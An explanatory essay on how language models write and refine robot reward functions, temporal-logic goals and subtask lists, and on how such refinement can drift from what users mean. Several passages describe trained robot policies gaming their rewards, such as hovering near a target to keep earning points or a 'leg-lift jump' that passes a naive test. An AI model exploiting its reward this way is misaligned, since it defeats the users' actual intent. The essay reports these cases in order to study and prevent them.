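# Specifying robot goals interactively with language models, and how refinement drifts from what the user meant

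## How a robot is given a goal

Specifying a robot's goal means putting what a person wants into a form that the robot can pursue. For a long time, specialists did this by programming control rules, steering the machine remotely or writing a mathematical score for it to maximise. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *Bridging Language and Action* that people without extensive training cannot use such methods. In recent years, researchers have used language models, the technology behind chatbots, to turn a person's ordinary description of a task into a formal goal. The robot acts on that goal, and the person and the model then revise it based on what the robot did.

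The written goal is the specification, and refinement means revising it repeatedly. Refinement should bring the robot's behavior closer to what the user wants, but it can also create a gap between them, called drift. People might naturally assume that drift stays small as long as a person stays in the loop. Testing that assumption requires knowing something about how a robot turns a sentence into movement.

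*HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) contains 27 simulated tasks for a humanoid robot, one of which is to move a box to a target. The tasks had no written instructions, so Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) wrote one for this task in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. It tells the robot to walk to the box, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it gently to the target. The box is a cube 80 cm on a side, and the target is roughly two metres away, at a spot that changes from run to run. The simulator's success test is much narrower than the instruction. A run succeeds as soon as the centre of the box is within 0.1 m of the target, measured along the floor, whether or not the robot kept contact with the box or pushed it gently.

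### From a reward to a behaviour

The state is the simulator's description of the scene at a given instant. For the package task, it includes the angles and speeds of the robot's joints, the position and speed of the box, and the positions of the target and both hands. An action is one command to the motors. For this robot, each action consists of 61 numbers that set target positions for its joints, and the robot receives a new action 50 times a second. A trajectory is the record of alternating states and actions in one run, which people usually watch as a video. Lee and colleagues capped runs at 500 steps, or ten seconds.

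The rule that picks an action in each state is the policy. Here the policy is a neural network, and before training its choices are close to random. Nobody programs the walking or the pushing. The designer supplies a reward function instead, a formula or short program that scores each step, and the computer searches for a policy that collects a high total. Rewards that come later usually count for less:

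```
total reward = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …
```

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues set it to 0.98 for the humanoid, so a reward one second (50 steps) away counts for about 36% of its full value, and one six seconds away for about 0.2%.

This search is called reinforcement learning. The algorithm lets the robot act, records the rewards, estimates how much total reward each action tends to lead to, and shifts the policy toward the actions with higher estimates. It repeats this cycle many times. Lee and colleagues trained each humanoid policy for 10 million steps, which would be about 56 hours of movement for a single robot. Sferrazza and colleagues built a simulator because real humanoids are expensive, fragile and unsafe to experiment on. Even in simulation, the standard algorithms they tried fell short of success on most of the 27 tasks.

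The simplest reward for the package task would be 1 when the box arrives and 0 at all other times. Yao and colleagues call this kind of reward sparse. It is easy to write, but a robot that moves at random almost never delivers a box, so the algorithm has next to nothing to learn from. A dense reward adds small amounts along the way, for instance for getting closer to the box. This speeds up learning but gives the designer many more chances to make a mistake. The learning algorithm never receives the instruction, so the rewards are its only evidence of what the user wants.

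### What the language model works from

A language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to estimate which words are likely to come next. With further training, it can answer questions and write computer code. Its context is everything it receives before it produces an answer. When the model writes a reward for the package task, the context contains the instruction and a description of the simulator's code, including the test of success. In later rounds, it also contains the previous version of the reward and a report on how the robot behaved. If the user knows that the package holds glassware but hasn't mentioned it, the context lacks that fact, and the model can at best guess that packages tend to be breakable.

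A vision-language model takes images as well as text. In Lee and colleagues' system, such a model receives up to 20 still images from a trajectory per query, along with the reward values at those moments, and writes a judgement of what the robot did. It can therefore detect problems with how the robot moves, such as crawling when it should walk, that the designer may not have written a measurement for. Vision-language-action models produce the motor commands themselves, often without a written goal that the user could inspect.

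### The goal as reward code

Here is a reward for the package task, shortened from the code that Lee and colleagues publish. Their version has eleven small terms and the same large bonus.

```
reward per step = 0.15 × closeness
                + 0.15 × contact
                + 0.05 × contact × pace
                + 8.00 × delivered
```

Closeness is 1 − tanh(d/3), where d is the distance in metres between the box and the target, so it rises from near 0 when the box is far away to 1 when it is at the target. Contact is 1 when both hands are in place at the back of the box. Pace is 1 when the box moves toward the target at 0.4 metres per second and falls at slower or faster speeds. Delivered is 1 once the box is within 0.1 metres of the target.

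Reward code is good at expressing degrees and trade-offs, and it gives the algorithm something to learn from at every step. For example, a robot earns about 0.26 points per step when it pushes a box at the right pace, one metre from the target, with its hands mostly in place (contact of 0.8). It earns about 0.10 per step when a kicked box slides past the same spot with no hands near it.

Every term can compensate for every other, so the code makes none of them mandatory. The totals can also favour behaviour nobody intended. If the robot stops with both hands on the box, just outside the 0.1 m circle, it keeps earning about 0.31 points per step. Delivering the box would earn 8 points and end the run, but waiting earns more than that within a second. Something similar seems to have happened in another of Lee and colleagues' tasks, where a robot arm had to plug in a charger but hovered in front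 of the socket until time ran out. The vision-language model that reviewed the run attributed this to a reward that levelled off near the opening.

Changing the sign of the small terms produces the opposite problem. For the related task of pushing a box across a table, Sferrazza and colleagues wrote a reward that gives 1000 points on arrival and subtracts the distance from the box to its destination and a tenth of the distance from the left hand to the box. The robot now loses points at every step, so one that bats the box into place will usually score higher than one that eases it there. A reward in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), which gives 30 points per delivered object and subtracts 1 per time step, also favours haste, but the designers add a separate reward for the user's preferences about how to do the job.

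Reward code can also only score what the simulator measures. Lee and colleagues' initial code calculates "contact" from the positions of the hands, without a touch sensor, so hands that hover a centimetre behind the box score about nine tenths of the full amount. "Gently" has no term, so the speed of the box has to stand in for it. An ordinary reward function scores one step at a time, so a condition such as "do not let go once you have started" needs an extra variable that records what has happened so far.

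A layperson could probably read the four lines above and see that contact matters, but would find it harder to work out that the robot may prefer to wait. The full version has roughly a hundred lines, including exponentials and dot products.

### The goal as a formula in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what happens over time. In the definitions of *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a reward function gives a policy an expected total reward, while a formula in linear temporal logic assigns each whole trajectory a 1 if the trajectory satisfies the formula and a 0 if it does not.

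The building blocks are plain statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the robot is touching the box". Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, define the operators that connect them. "Always" (written G, for globally) means that a statement holds at every moment from now on. "Eventually" (F, for future) means that it holds at some moment, now or later. "A until B" (U) means that B comes true at some point and that A holds at every moment before then. There is also "next" (X), for the step that follows immediately. A version of the package task could look like this:

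```
F delivered
∧ (¬touching U behind)
∧ G (touching ⇒ (touching U delivered))
∧ G (speed ≤ 0.5)
```

In words, the box must eventually reach the target. The robot must get behind the box before touching it, and whenever it touches the box, it must stay in contact until the box is delivered. The box must never move faster than half a metre per second (an illustrative figure). A kick now fails because contact ends before delivery, and points earned elsewhere cannot make up for that.

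The last line uses an extension called signal temporal logic, which allows thresholds on measured quantities and time limits such as "eventually, within ten seconds". Tumova and colleagues explain how to turn such a formula into a score, called its robustness. For "always", the score is the smallest margin over the whole run. If the box peaks at 0.45 metres per second, the margin on the speed limit is 0.05. If it jolts once to 0.9, the margin is −0.4, however smooth the rest of the run was. Under a reward function, the same jolt would be one slightly worse step out of several hundred.

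The formula also has gaps. "Touching" is true whether the robot uses its palms or leans on the box with its chest. The plain version provides no way to prefer a more careful run among those that satisfy the formula. A planner can sometimes prove that its plan satisfies the formula, but the proof covers only what the formula contains. The proof also depends on an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings, which Tumova and colleagues caution is rarely available in practice.

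There is only poor evidence for researchers' frequent claim that such formulas are easy for humans to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, many of them without training in the field, whether a given formula would guarantee that a team wins a simple game of capture the flag. On average, participants chose the correct answer from three options 45% of the time. The formulas had between 17 and 49 symbols, so the package formula would be among the shorter ones. For a given question, some participants saw a raw formula and others saw an indented English rendering or a decision tree. They tended to prefer the English, but it did not make them measurably more accurate. They also tended to judge that a formula guaranteed a win, and were wrong more often than right when it allowed the team to lose. The game was new to everyone, and practice with a familiar robot might help.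 Training is only a partial remedy, though. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, catalogued misconceptions about linear temporal logic among students and researchers who had studied it. As Siu and colleagues summarise the results, people made many of their mistakes when translating from English to logic and did better in the other direction.

### The goal as a list of subtasks

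A subtask list breaks the job into stages. The vision-language model in Lee and colleagues' system drew up seven for the package task, in substance these:

1. Stand upright and steady.
2. Walk to the box and get behind it.
3. Place both hands firmly on its rear face.
4. Line up the body and the box with the target.
5. Push forward with good balance and at a steady pace.
6. Keep pushing, and adjust the force so that the box moves smoothly.
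7. Bring the box to within 0.1 m of the target and stop.

Anyone can read this list, and it conveys order and manner in a way that the reward code does not. However, most of the precision is gone. The list doesn't define how firm "firmly" is or when stage 4 ends. Conditions that should last through several stages are also easy to lose. The short form of the instruction was to maintain contact, but the list includes only establishing contact in stage 3, with no mention of it in the four later stages.

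The robot also needs a way to turn each line of the list into motion. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, the stages are skills such as going to an object or delivering it, each of which takes many actions. In Lee and colleagues' system, the model writes a reward term for each subtask, and the robot learns the motions through reinforcement learning. So a user who approves the list has approved only a summary of the code the robot learns from.

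### Why people stopped writing goals by hand

Lee and colleagues describe designing rewards by hand as slow, brittle and dominated by trial and error. This is partly because a reward combines several competing aims into one number. A humanoid that pushes a box must balance, walk, make contact and push, and too much weight on any one of these upsets the others. Trials are also slow, because a designer cannot see what a reward does until a policy has learned from it. Based on the totals that Lee and colleagues give for a full search, each reward tried on the humanoid took roughly six to nine hours on a graphics processor. The designer then has to start again for the next task.

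Formulas have a similar history. Yao and colleagues call writing them complex and time-consuming, and researchers have tried structured English, graphical editors and learning from demonstrations instead. A language model can draft a reward, a formula or a list from a sentence of plain English. Reward code is also attractive because it runs quickly in a simulator and a programmer can still edit it. Robotics benchmarks still come with hand-written rewards, but a model can now write the first draft and do most of the revising.

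### Three parties to one goal

With the language model in the middle, three parties have a hand in the goal: the user, the language model, and the robot's learner or planner, meaning the algorithm that turns the specification into behaviour. Lee and colleagues give a definition of the design problem that helps to keep them apart. The aim is to find the reward function R that maximises

```
S( L(E, R), I )
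```

where E is the simulated environment, L is the learning algorithm, which produces a policy from E and R, and I is the instruction. S is a score for how well the policy's behaviour matches the instruction. The user enters this expression only through I. If the instruction omits something that the user cares about, a system can solve the problem perfectly and still deliver the wrong behaviour.

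Errors can enter between the user and the language model. Lee and colleagues say they intended a gentle push, but the short form of their instruction does not include the word "gentle" (a longer version does mention regulated force and smooth movement). Errors can also enter between the language model and the learner, when the code translates a good instruction poorly, for example by counting hands that hover behind the box as contact. And they can enter between the learner and the user, who sees a few seconds of video from a policy that may behave differently when the target is somewhere else.

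These errors are hard to trace from the outcome. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a review of the literature on robots that handle objects over many steps, describes how a mistake in interpreting an instruction can stay hidden through planning and surface only when the robot touches something much later. Suppose the user sees the humanoid shove the package along with its chest. The instruction may have been vague, the code may have given contact too little weight, or the policy may have needed more training. Each fault needs a different repair. If the fault was in the training and the user rewords the instruction, they change a goal that was already right.

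## How a language model and a user revise a goal together

A user who sees the humanoid shove the package along with its chest can object, and the language model can rewrite the goal. Almost every system of this kind repeats the same cycle. The user gives an instruction, the model writes a specification, and a learner or planner turns it into behaviour. The user watches some of that behaviour and responds, and the model revises the specification. The systems differ mostly in the form of the response, which can be a sentence, a choice between videos, a tick in a box or a push on the robot's arm. That form matters a good deal for drift, because anything the user left out of the instruction can reach the specification only through the response.

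### One round, step by step

As before, I is the instruction, E the simulated environment and L the learning algorithm. With M for the language model, round k looks like this:

```
R₁    = M(I, E)                        first specification
πₖ    = L(E, Rₖ)                       training
vₖ    = a few recorded runs of πₖ      what the user sees
fₖ    = the user's response to vₖ      feedback
Rₖ₊₁  = M(I, E, Rₖ, fₖ, statistics)    new version
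```

The user's instruction leaves out whatever they take for granted. To write the first specification, the model has to add numbers nobody gave it, such as the weight on contact and the preferred pace in the package reward. In the finished code, a term the user requested looks the same as a term the model added to keep the robot upright, and a later revision can change either.

The learner works only from the scores, so even the comments the model wrote into the code have no effect on it. Training produces a policy, which nobody can read, and statistics such as the average of each reward term over the course of training.

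The user usually gets a short video, which leaves out the forces on the box, the runs the computer did not record and, in most systems, the code. The user then has to give feedback in a form the system accepts. A comment such as "slower" gives a direction but no amount or reason. If the user is worried about the glassware, a slow push that ends with a bump against the wall would follow the comment and still be wrong.

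Finally, the model combines the response with the previous code and the statistics. It may change a single number or rewrite the whole program. How much it keeps from earlier rounds depends on what the system puts into the context and how the model interprets it.

### Sentences, comments and statistics

Three systems from 2023 set the pattern for much of the later work. In the first, a user steers the robot by talking to it. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used the language model GPT-4 in two stages. The model first fills in a template that describes the desired motion in plain English. It then turns this description into settings for a reward of fixed form:

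```
reward = − Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ( rᵢ(state, action, ψᵢ) )
```

Each r is the gap between a measured quantity and its target ψ, such as h − ψ for the height of the robot's body. The function n turns the gap into a cost that is lowest when the gap is zero, and w is the weight of that cost. Engineers wrote the list of gaps in advance, and the model sets the targets and weights. When Yu, Gileadi and colleagues left out the plain-English description and the task was to open a drawer, the model often included a reward for an open drawer but none for moving the hand to the handle.

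A controller then finds the motion without any training. Using a method called model predictive control, it plans a short sequence of actions in a physics simulation, carries out the first one and plans again from the new state. The user can therefore watch the simulated robot in real time and respond at once. In one task, the instructions were to lift the front right paw and then to lift it "even higher". If the model had first set the paw's target height to 10 cm, for example, it would have to interpret "even higher" relative to that number and decide how much to add. In a longer demonstration, four instructions got a four-legged robot to stand up and do a moonwalk.

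Users can build up a goal through this kind of conversation as well as correct one. In another task, the user approves each step and then adds the next, asking the robot to lift one paw, then two, and then to spin fast. The system reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which the model could only combine ready-made skills. These results are weak evidence about revision, though, because only two of the tasks contained follow-up instructions. The fixed list of gaps also limits what a correction can achieve. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues give "walk gracefully" as a request that is hard to express in terms the system can use, and their rewards cannot change over time. In the package task, "do not let go once you have started" would not fit any of the gaps.

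*TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) removed the fixed list. Its language model writes the reward as free-form Python code from the instruction, a compact description of the simulator and sometimes an expert's reward for a similar task. The code can therefore contain stages, such as one reward for approaching a cube and another for lifting it. Before training, the system runs the code and returns any error messages to the model. This reduced the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero. Training takes between half an hour and ten hours. Afterwards, the user sees a video and a learning curve, but no code, and writes a comment. The model then rewrites the reward, and training starts again.

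The instruction to make a four-legged robot lie down, for example, did not specify which way up it should be. When the robot ended up on the wrong side, the user commented that its torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and the next policy produced that position. Xie and colleagues also consider a robot that opens a cabinet by pulling on the edge of the door. The user might comment "use the door handles" because the edge is easier to damage. The comment doesn't mention damage, so a robot that yanks the handle would still satisfy it.

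How much a comment helped depended on the draft it was meant to improve. Xie and colleagues tested this on stacking one cube on another, with three samples and two rounds of comments. The success rate rose from zero to nearly one when the first draft had drawn on an expert's example, and rose less when it had not. Xie and colleagues designed the system for people who cannot program, but they wrote the comments themselves. They followed the rule of looking only at the video and the learning curve, but they knew what a reward function needs, so an ordinary user's comments might have been less useful.

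The third system has no user in the rounds at all. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues let GPT-4 write a batch of reward functions, 16 per round in the original set-up. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The model writes the batch from the task description and the simulator's code.
2. The learner trains a policy on each function that runs.
3. A task score, which people have programmed in advance, ranks the policies.
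4. The best function goes back to the model, together with statistics on how each of its terms and the task score developed during training.
5. The model writes a new batch of variants of that function, and the cycle repeats.

The model uses the statistics to decide which part of the code to edit. If the term for contact stays near zero throughout training, the robot has probably never found the box, and the model can add a reward for approaching it. When Ma, Liang and colleagues reduced the feedback to the task score alone, performance fell by 28.6% on average on one of their two sets of tasks. With the full feedback, the results matched or exceeded those of human-written rewards on every task in that set, and on 15 of the 20 tasks in the other. Some of the best reward functions correlated only weakly with the human-written ones. This difference is welcome if the task score captures what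 the user wants, but the search cannot detect when the user dislikes a behaviour that scores well.

The person's work in Eureka therefore ends before the search begins. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) argue in *REvolve* that relying on a measure of success is circular, because anyone who could write a good one could just as easily write a good reward. This seems too strong for a task like delivering a box, where one line of code can check whether the box has arrived and the hard part is guiding the robot there. They have a point about tasks like driving well, because any formula for good driving would be hard to write for the same reasons as the reward.

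### People in place of the score

Hazra and colleagues kept the search and replaced the programmed score with human judgement. The tasks were driving a simulated car, making a humanoid run and opening a door with a robot hand. Evaluators watched pairs of clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long for the driving task, and chose the one they preferred. They also ticked boxes to mark which aspects were satisfactory and which needed improvement. The Elo method, which is used to rank chess players, converted the choices into a score for each reward function, and the ticked feedback was added to the model's context.

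REvolve also searches differently from Eureka, which keeps only the best function from each round. Hazra and colleagues criticise this as greedy because a weak function may contain one good idea. REvolve keeps a population of functions in 13 groups. To produce a new function, the model either changes one term of an existing function or combines terms from two. REvolve is more likely to build on highly rated functions, and it keeps a new function if its rating is at least the average of its group.

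New evaluators then compared the final policies. For driving, the search with human feedback produced a policy rated 1575, and the same search with an automatic score produced one rated 1529. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means viewers would prefer the first policy in about 57% of pairs, and the figure would be about 60% in the other two tasks. Human judgement seems to have helped modestly, but the results rest on only two repetitions of each search because training takes so much computation. One generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors.

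The procedure also changes whose goal the robot pursues. Ten evaluators each judged 20 pairs per generation. If half of them like a cautious driver and half a brisk one, the ratings will favour something in between, which may suit nobody. That compromise may be acceptable for a car that many people will ride in, but pooled ratings are a poor model of one user who wants a package moved in a particular way.

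### In-Context Preference Learning

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, 2026) requires far less of a single user. In each round, the model writes six reward functions, and the learner trains a policy on each. The user then watches a video of each policy and enters the numbers of the best and the worst. After five rounds, the user chooses a winner from the five favourites. The user writes no comments and never sees the code.

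Besides the two numbers, the model receives the code behind the best and worst videos and the values each reward term took during training. It also receives a record of how the earlier favourites' rewards developed and a second language model's description of how each favourite differs from the one before it.

Yu, Tan and colleagues count the user's effort in pairwise comparisons. Finding the best of K videos takes K − 1 comparisons, since each one eliminates a video. Finding the worst of the remaining K − 1 takes another K − 2. After N rounds, choosing among the N favourites takes N − 1. The total is

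```
Q = N·[(K − 1) + (K − 2)] + (N − 1)
  = 2N(K − 1) − 1
  = 2·5·5 − 1
  = 49
```

The user makes eleven choices, two in each round and one at the end, and these carry very little information. Each round has 6 × 5 = 30 possible answers, and only the first four rounds lead to new code, so the user sends the model at most about 20 bits (4 × log₂ 30). Four random letters of the alphabet hold almost as much. But the user does not need words for what they like, which avoids the problem with "walk gracefully".

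The revisions can be correspondingly small. *ICPL* (2024), an earlier version of the same paper, includes the code from a search in which a program stood in for the user. The instruction was to make a humanoid run as fast as possible. The first version of the code gave half the weight to speed, a quarter to staying close to 5 metres per second and a quarter to small motor commands, which make motion smoother. By the fourth round, speed had 80% of the weight and the other two had 10% each. The fifth version moved some weight from speed to an upright posture. The task score rose from 5.8 to 8.2. The instruction set no target speed, but the model added the target of 5 metres per second and kept it in all five versions.

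#### The comparison with 15,000 queries

The main experiment also used simulated users. On nine standard tasks, the simulated user picked the best and worst reward functions in each round according to a human-designed task score. Yu, Tan and colleagues compared ICPL with three methods that learn a reward from scratch by training a neural network on 49, 150, 1,500 or 15,000 pairwise comparisons. On the two easiest tasks, every method reached the maximum score. On the other seven, none of the three methods matched ICPL with any number of comparisons. For a four-legged robot that runs, ICPL scored 12.0 and the best of the other methods scored 9.4. For a robot hand that turns an object, the scores were 13.2 and 0.3. Yu, Tan and colleagues conclude that ICPL reduces human effort at least thirtyfold.

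Feedback probably accounts for little of this advantage. The language model starts with the task description and the simulator's code, which the other methods lack. Yu, Tan and colleagues also ran a version in which the model wrote the same number of functions, 30 per search, without any feedback. This version also beat every competitor that had 15,000 comparisons on all seven harder tasks.

The headline scores are also the highest from five searches, each of which trained 30 policies. A user who runs the search once should expect a lower score. Yu, Tan and colleagues acknowledge this and add averages over all rounds, which also favour ICPL over the methods that start from scratch. The separate question of what preferences contribute is best answered by comparing ICPL with the version without feedback.

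#### The trial with real people

Five volunteers without prior experience worked on five of these tasks. The table gives the final scores, with the gain over no feedback in brackets.

| Task | No feedback | Simulated preferences | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter flies to a position | −0.0410 | −0.0195 (+52.4%) | −0.0183 (+55.4%) |
| Four-legged "ant" runs | 9.350 | 12.040 (+28.8%) | 11.142 (+19.2%) |
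| Humanoid runs | 8.306 | 9.227 (+11.1%) | 8.392 (+1.0%) |
| Shadow hand turns an object | 9.476 | 13.231 (+39.6%) | 10.740 (+13.3%) |
| Allegro hand turns an object | 23.876 | 25.030 (+4.8%) | 24.134 (+1.1%) |

Yu, Tan and colleagues report an average gain of 27.4% for simulated preferences and 18.4% for volunteers, although the five gains listed for the volunteers average 18.0%. More than half of the volunteers' average gain comes from the quadcopter. Its scores are so close to zero that a tiny improvement is a large percentage gain, and the standard deviation is more than ten times that improvement. Without the quadcopter, the volunteers' average gain is about 9%.

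Other features of the trial make it hard to interpret. The volunteers worked with a newer language model, GPT-4o, while the figures for no feedback appear to come from the earlier experiments with GPT-4, which may have made the volunteers' results look better. But the volunteers were also at a disadvantage, because they had to choose the winning policy by eye, while in the other two conditions it was selected by task score. There also seems to have been only one volunteer per task. The volunteers' choices may well have helped with the ant and the Shadow hand, but the trial is too small to determine by how much.

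In the first round of one session with the running humanoid, a volunteer compared videos of six policies without seeing their task scores, which were 0.6, 2.7, 4.5, 0.2, 2.5 and 5.9. The volunteer ruled out two robots that mostly spun around and two that were slower. Of the remaining two, they chose the one that scored 4.5 over the one that scored 5.9, because the two ran in slightly different directions and the slower one looked faster on video. The volunteer's favourite in the last round still scored 7.0.

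*ICPL* also includes the code from this session, which contains an error the volunteer could not have caught. According to the comments in the code, three terms penalise high force, unnatural joint positions and large movements. The code first calculates exp(−force), which is close to 1 when the robot uses little force and close to 0 when it uses a lot, and then subtracts the result from the reward. The robot therefore loses more reward for moving gently than for moving violently. All five of the volunteer's favourites have this error in all three terms, and the model doubled the weights of these terms in the third round. The terms are so small next to the reward for speed that they probably made no visible difference, but a reversed penalty on force could matter a great deal in a task like moving glassware.

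#### The leg-lift jump

The strongest evidence that a person's input helps comes from the task of making a humanoid "jump like a real human", which had no programmed score. The model's early rewards mostly produced a trick that Yu, Tan and colleagues call the leg-lift jump. The robot raises one leg, pushes off with the other and lowers the raised leg to stay in the air longer. The robot leaves the ground, so it would pass a simple test for jumping. Reward functions that led to this behaviour improved little in later rounds.

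In the first round, the volunteer passed over the leg-lift jump and chose a robot whose movement looked like an attempt to jump with both legs, though it never left the ground. The volunteer saw promise in this attempt, which a score based on height would have ranked lower. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before taking off. Yu, Tan and colleagues then showed 20 other people this jump next to the best result without feedback, which a volunteer had picked from five searches. Seventeen preferred the jump developed with feedback. The vote compared only one pair of videos, and the session they describe in detail is one that worked, so it is unclear how often a user would get this far.

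Patience is a practical limit, since the volunteers waited several hours for each new set of videos and a session lasted two to three days. In Lee and colleagues' system, a vision-language model reviews the videos instead, so the search can continue overnight. The user then contributes only the instruction, so conditions they didn't state can no longer enter the specification.

### By hand, in mid-task and for next time

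Some forms of feedback do not have to wait for training. If a robot arm carries a cup too high above the table, and the arm is built to yield to touch, the user can simply push it down. The push shows exactly where and when the motion was wrong, and it requires no words. One way to turn it into a change of goal is to describe both paths by a few measured features and shift the weights of the reward toward the path that the user chose:

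```
new weights = old weights
            + step size × (features of pushed path − features of planned path)
```

Suppose the planned path was 40 cm above the table and the user pushed the arm down to 15 cm. The difference in height is −25 cm, so the weight on height falls and the robot will carry the next cup lower. But if the same push also moved the cup 10 cm closer to a laptop, the formula will count closeness to the laptop as a preference, because a push specifies the motion precisely but not the reason for it. Pushing also works only for behaviour that a hand can guide, so it would be little help in teaching a humanoid to run.

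Users can also make requests while the robot is working. In a system like that of Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, the controller replans continually, so a new reward can take effect in the middle of a motion. A policy trained on a fixed reward needs more training before it can follow a new one, so mid-task requests to such a robot have to change something above the policy, such as the list of steps or the choice of object.

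Chen and Zhou (2026), in *WCM*, describe a robot that works at this level. They argue that the vision-language-action models behind many current robots use a command mainly to choose actions, and give the user few ways to redirect, correct or teach the robot during the task. The company that funded their work owns the system, so they have an interest in contrasting it with other models. Users may well be able to replace one command with another on a robot that runs a vision-language-action model.

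Their own robot consists of an arm on a wheeled base and cost less than $2,000, not counting the computer that does the reasoning. Before each step, a language model receives the current scene, the user's latest instruction and relevant memories. It produces an explanation, an action and the outcome that it expects:

```
(explanation, action, expected outcome) = f(scene, instruction, memory)
```

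The robot carries out each action while the model works on the next one. If the outcome differs too much from what was expected, or if the user has said something new, the system either discards the waiting actions and plans again from the new situation or asks the user for clarification. The user can therefore revise the goal, the object and the order of the steps through conversation. Gripping, reaching and the other motor skills come from a fixed library, so a remark like "hold it more softly" would help only if a skill allows for it. The robot succeeded in 73.8% of runs on average across nine tasks, such as fetching objects and opening drawers. This rate is for whole tasks, so it does not show how reliably the robot follows a correction mid-task.

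Chen and Zhou's robot also stores corrections for later. In a teaching mode, the user talks it through a difficult job, pointing out what to attend to, which part to handle and when to move on. The robot saves the procedure and can reuse it for similar tasks. It could not reliably take a screwdriver to a drawer before teaching, but it succeeded in 69% of runs afterwards, and in 82% once Chen and Zhou had also trained the language model on the recorded sessions.

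Storing a correction saves the user from repeating it, but also separates it from the situation that prompted it. "Slower, this one has glasses in it" might become a rule for all packages, or it might be lost when the next box looks different. In Chen and Zhou's system, other language models edit the recorded sessions before training, removing detours and correcting steps that seem inconsistent. If the user took a detour on purpose, for instance to keep a screwdriver away from a child, these models could remove it as a flaw.

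## What counts as the user's intent, and what counts as drift

If a language model deletes a detour from a stored procedure, it has made a mistake only if the user wanted the detour. Every claim about drift depends on a judgement like this, so it requires a standard for what the user wanted and a way to trace the source of any departure from it.

### The candidates for "what the user meant"

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences their choices reveal, and the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed. He also considers the person's interests and moral values, but these matter more for which jobs a robot should refuse than for how it should push a box.

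The literal instruction is the easiest standard to apply because the words are on record. Gabriel illustrates the danger of taking instructions literally with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got his wish. A robot told to keep both hands on the package and bring it to the target meets this standard even if it rams the package across the room to the target, as long as both hands stay on it.

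A robot that followed the intention would not do this, because people who ask for a package to be moved normally want the contents undamaged. To infer this, a system must know a lot about how people use language and what they take for granted. Intentions can also be misinformed, and they are often incomplete. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who describes intentions as parts of larger plans that people fill in as they go. The user may have no view on whether the robot should push with its palms or its forearms until they watch a video that makes them consider it.

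In-Context Preference Learning relies almost entirely on the user's choices. But many reward functions fit any given set of choices. A user who prefers a slow push to a fast one may be worried about the glassware, the noise or the floor. Choices also reveal nothing about situations the user hasn't encountered, such as a child stepping in front of the robot. And people adapt their preferences to what seems available, a problem that both Gabriel and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raise. After watching thirty clumsy robots, a user may settle for the least clumsy one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of these but the wrong target in themselves.

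Informed preferences would correct some of these errors. Suppose the box sticks and jerks when the robot pushes it very slowly. A user who asks for the slowest possible push to protect the glassware would ask for a slightly faster one if they knew this. But nobody can observe what a better-informed user would want, so a system that acted on its own estimate would be overruling the user based on a guess.

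Robot systems mostly use the instruction as the standard for the user's intent. Lee and colleagues, for example, had a vision-language model rate videos of the finished policies against the instruction's text. This lets them judge how the robot makes a delivery separately from whether it succeeds, but the ratings can't reflect a condition that the text omits.

The user's intention is the better standard for studying drift, and their words and choices are evidence of it. A system with better information can still use it, for example by telling the user that slow pushing makes the box jerk and letting them decide. An unspoken condition is part of the intent if the user, on seeing the robot break it, would recognise it as something they had wanted all along. If they would have to decide on the spot, the intent didn't cover it. The two cases are hard to tell apart in practice because people sometimes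 form goals while they watch.

### A definition of drift

Let I(t) be the intent and S(t) the specification at round t. The gap between them is

```
g(t) = d( S(t), I(t) )
```

where d measures how far the behaviour that the specification favours falls short of what the user wants. Researchers have proposed various numerical versions of d, but the definition needs only a judgement of whether the gap has grown.

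Drift has to be judged by comparing behaviours, because two rewards with different wording can produce the same push, and a reward with all the right terms can favour a robot that waits beside the target. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) follow a similar principle in Drift-Bench++, a set of tests for software agents. They alter a user's request to create a misunderstanding, then run both the original and the altered request. The outcome must change if the alteration withholds a requirement, but stay the same if it only makes the phrasing more roundabout. They discard requests that fail this check.

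The user may change their mind after watching version t and before the model writes version t+1, so the change in the gap has two parts:

```
g(t+1) − g(t) =  d(S(t), I(t+1))   − d(S(t), I(t))      the intent moved
              +  d(S(t+1), I(t+1)) − d(S(t), I(t+1))    the specification moved
```

Drift in the strict sense occurs when the second line is positive, which means that a revision took the specification further from what the user wanted at the time. If the user decides that the push should be faster and the model changes the specification to match, there is no drift, because the specification moves toward the user's new intent, even though it moves away from the old one.

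The final gap is the sum of all these changes plus g(1), the gap in the first version. That initial gap is a misreading or an unnoticed omission. If nobody corrects it, its effects can become more obvious as the robot gets better at pursuing the wrong goal, but refinement did not cause it. For instance, the reversed penalty on force in the ICPL session was a misreading, because it was there from the first round. The model's later doubling of the penalty's weight was drift, because it made the specification slightly worse.

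A single overall score can hide drift. Suppose the user wants the robot to deliver a box, keep its hands on the box throughout, move slowly and stop softly. The first version achieves delivery and contact. The user says "slower", and the second version still achieves delivery, now at a slow pace, but gives contact so little weight that the robot lets go. Both versions miss two of the four conditions, so a count of missed conditions would not show that the user has lost one they already had. It is therefore better to apply the definition to each condition as well as to the whole.

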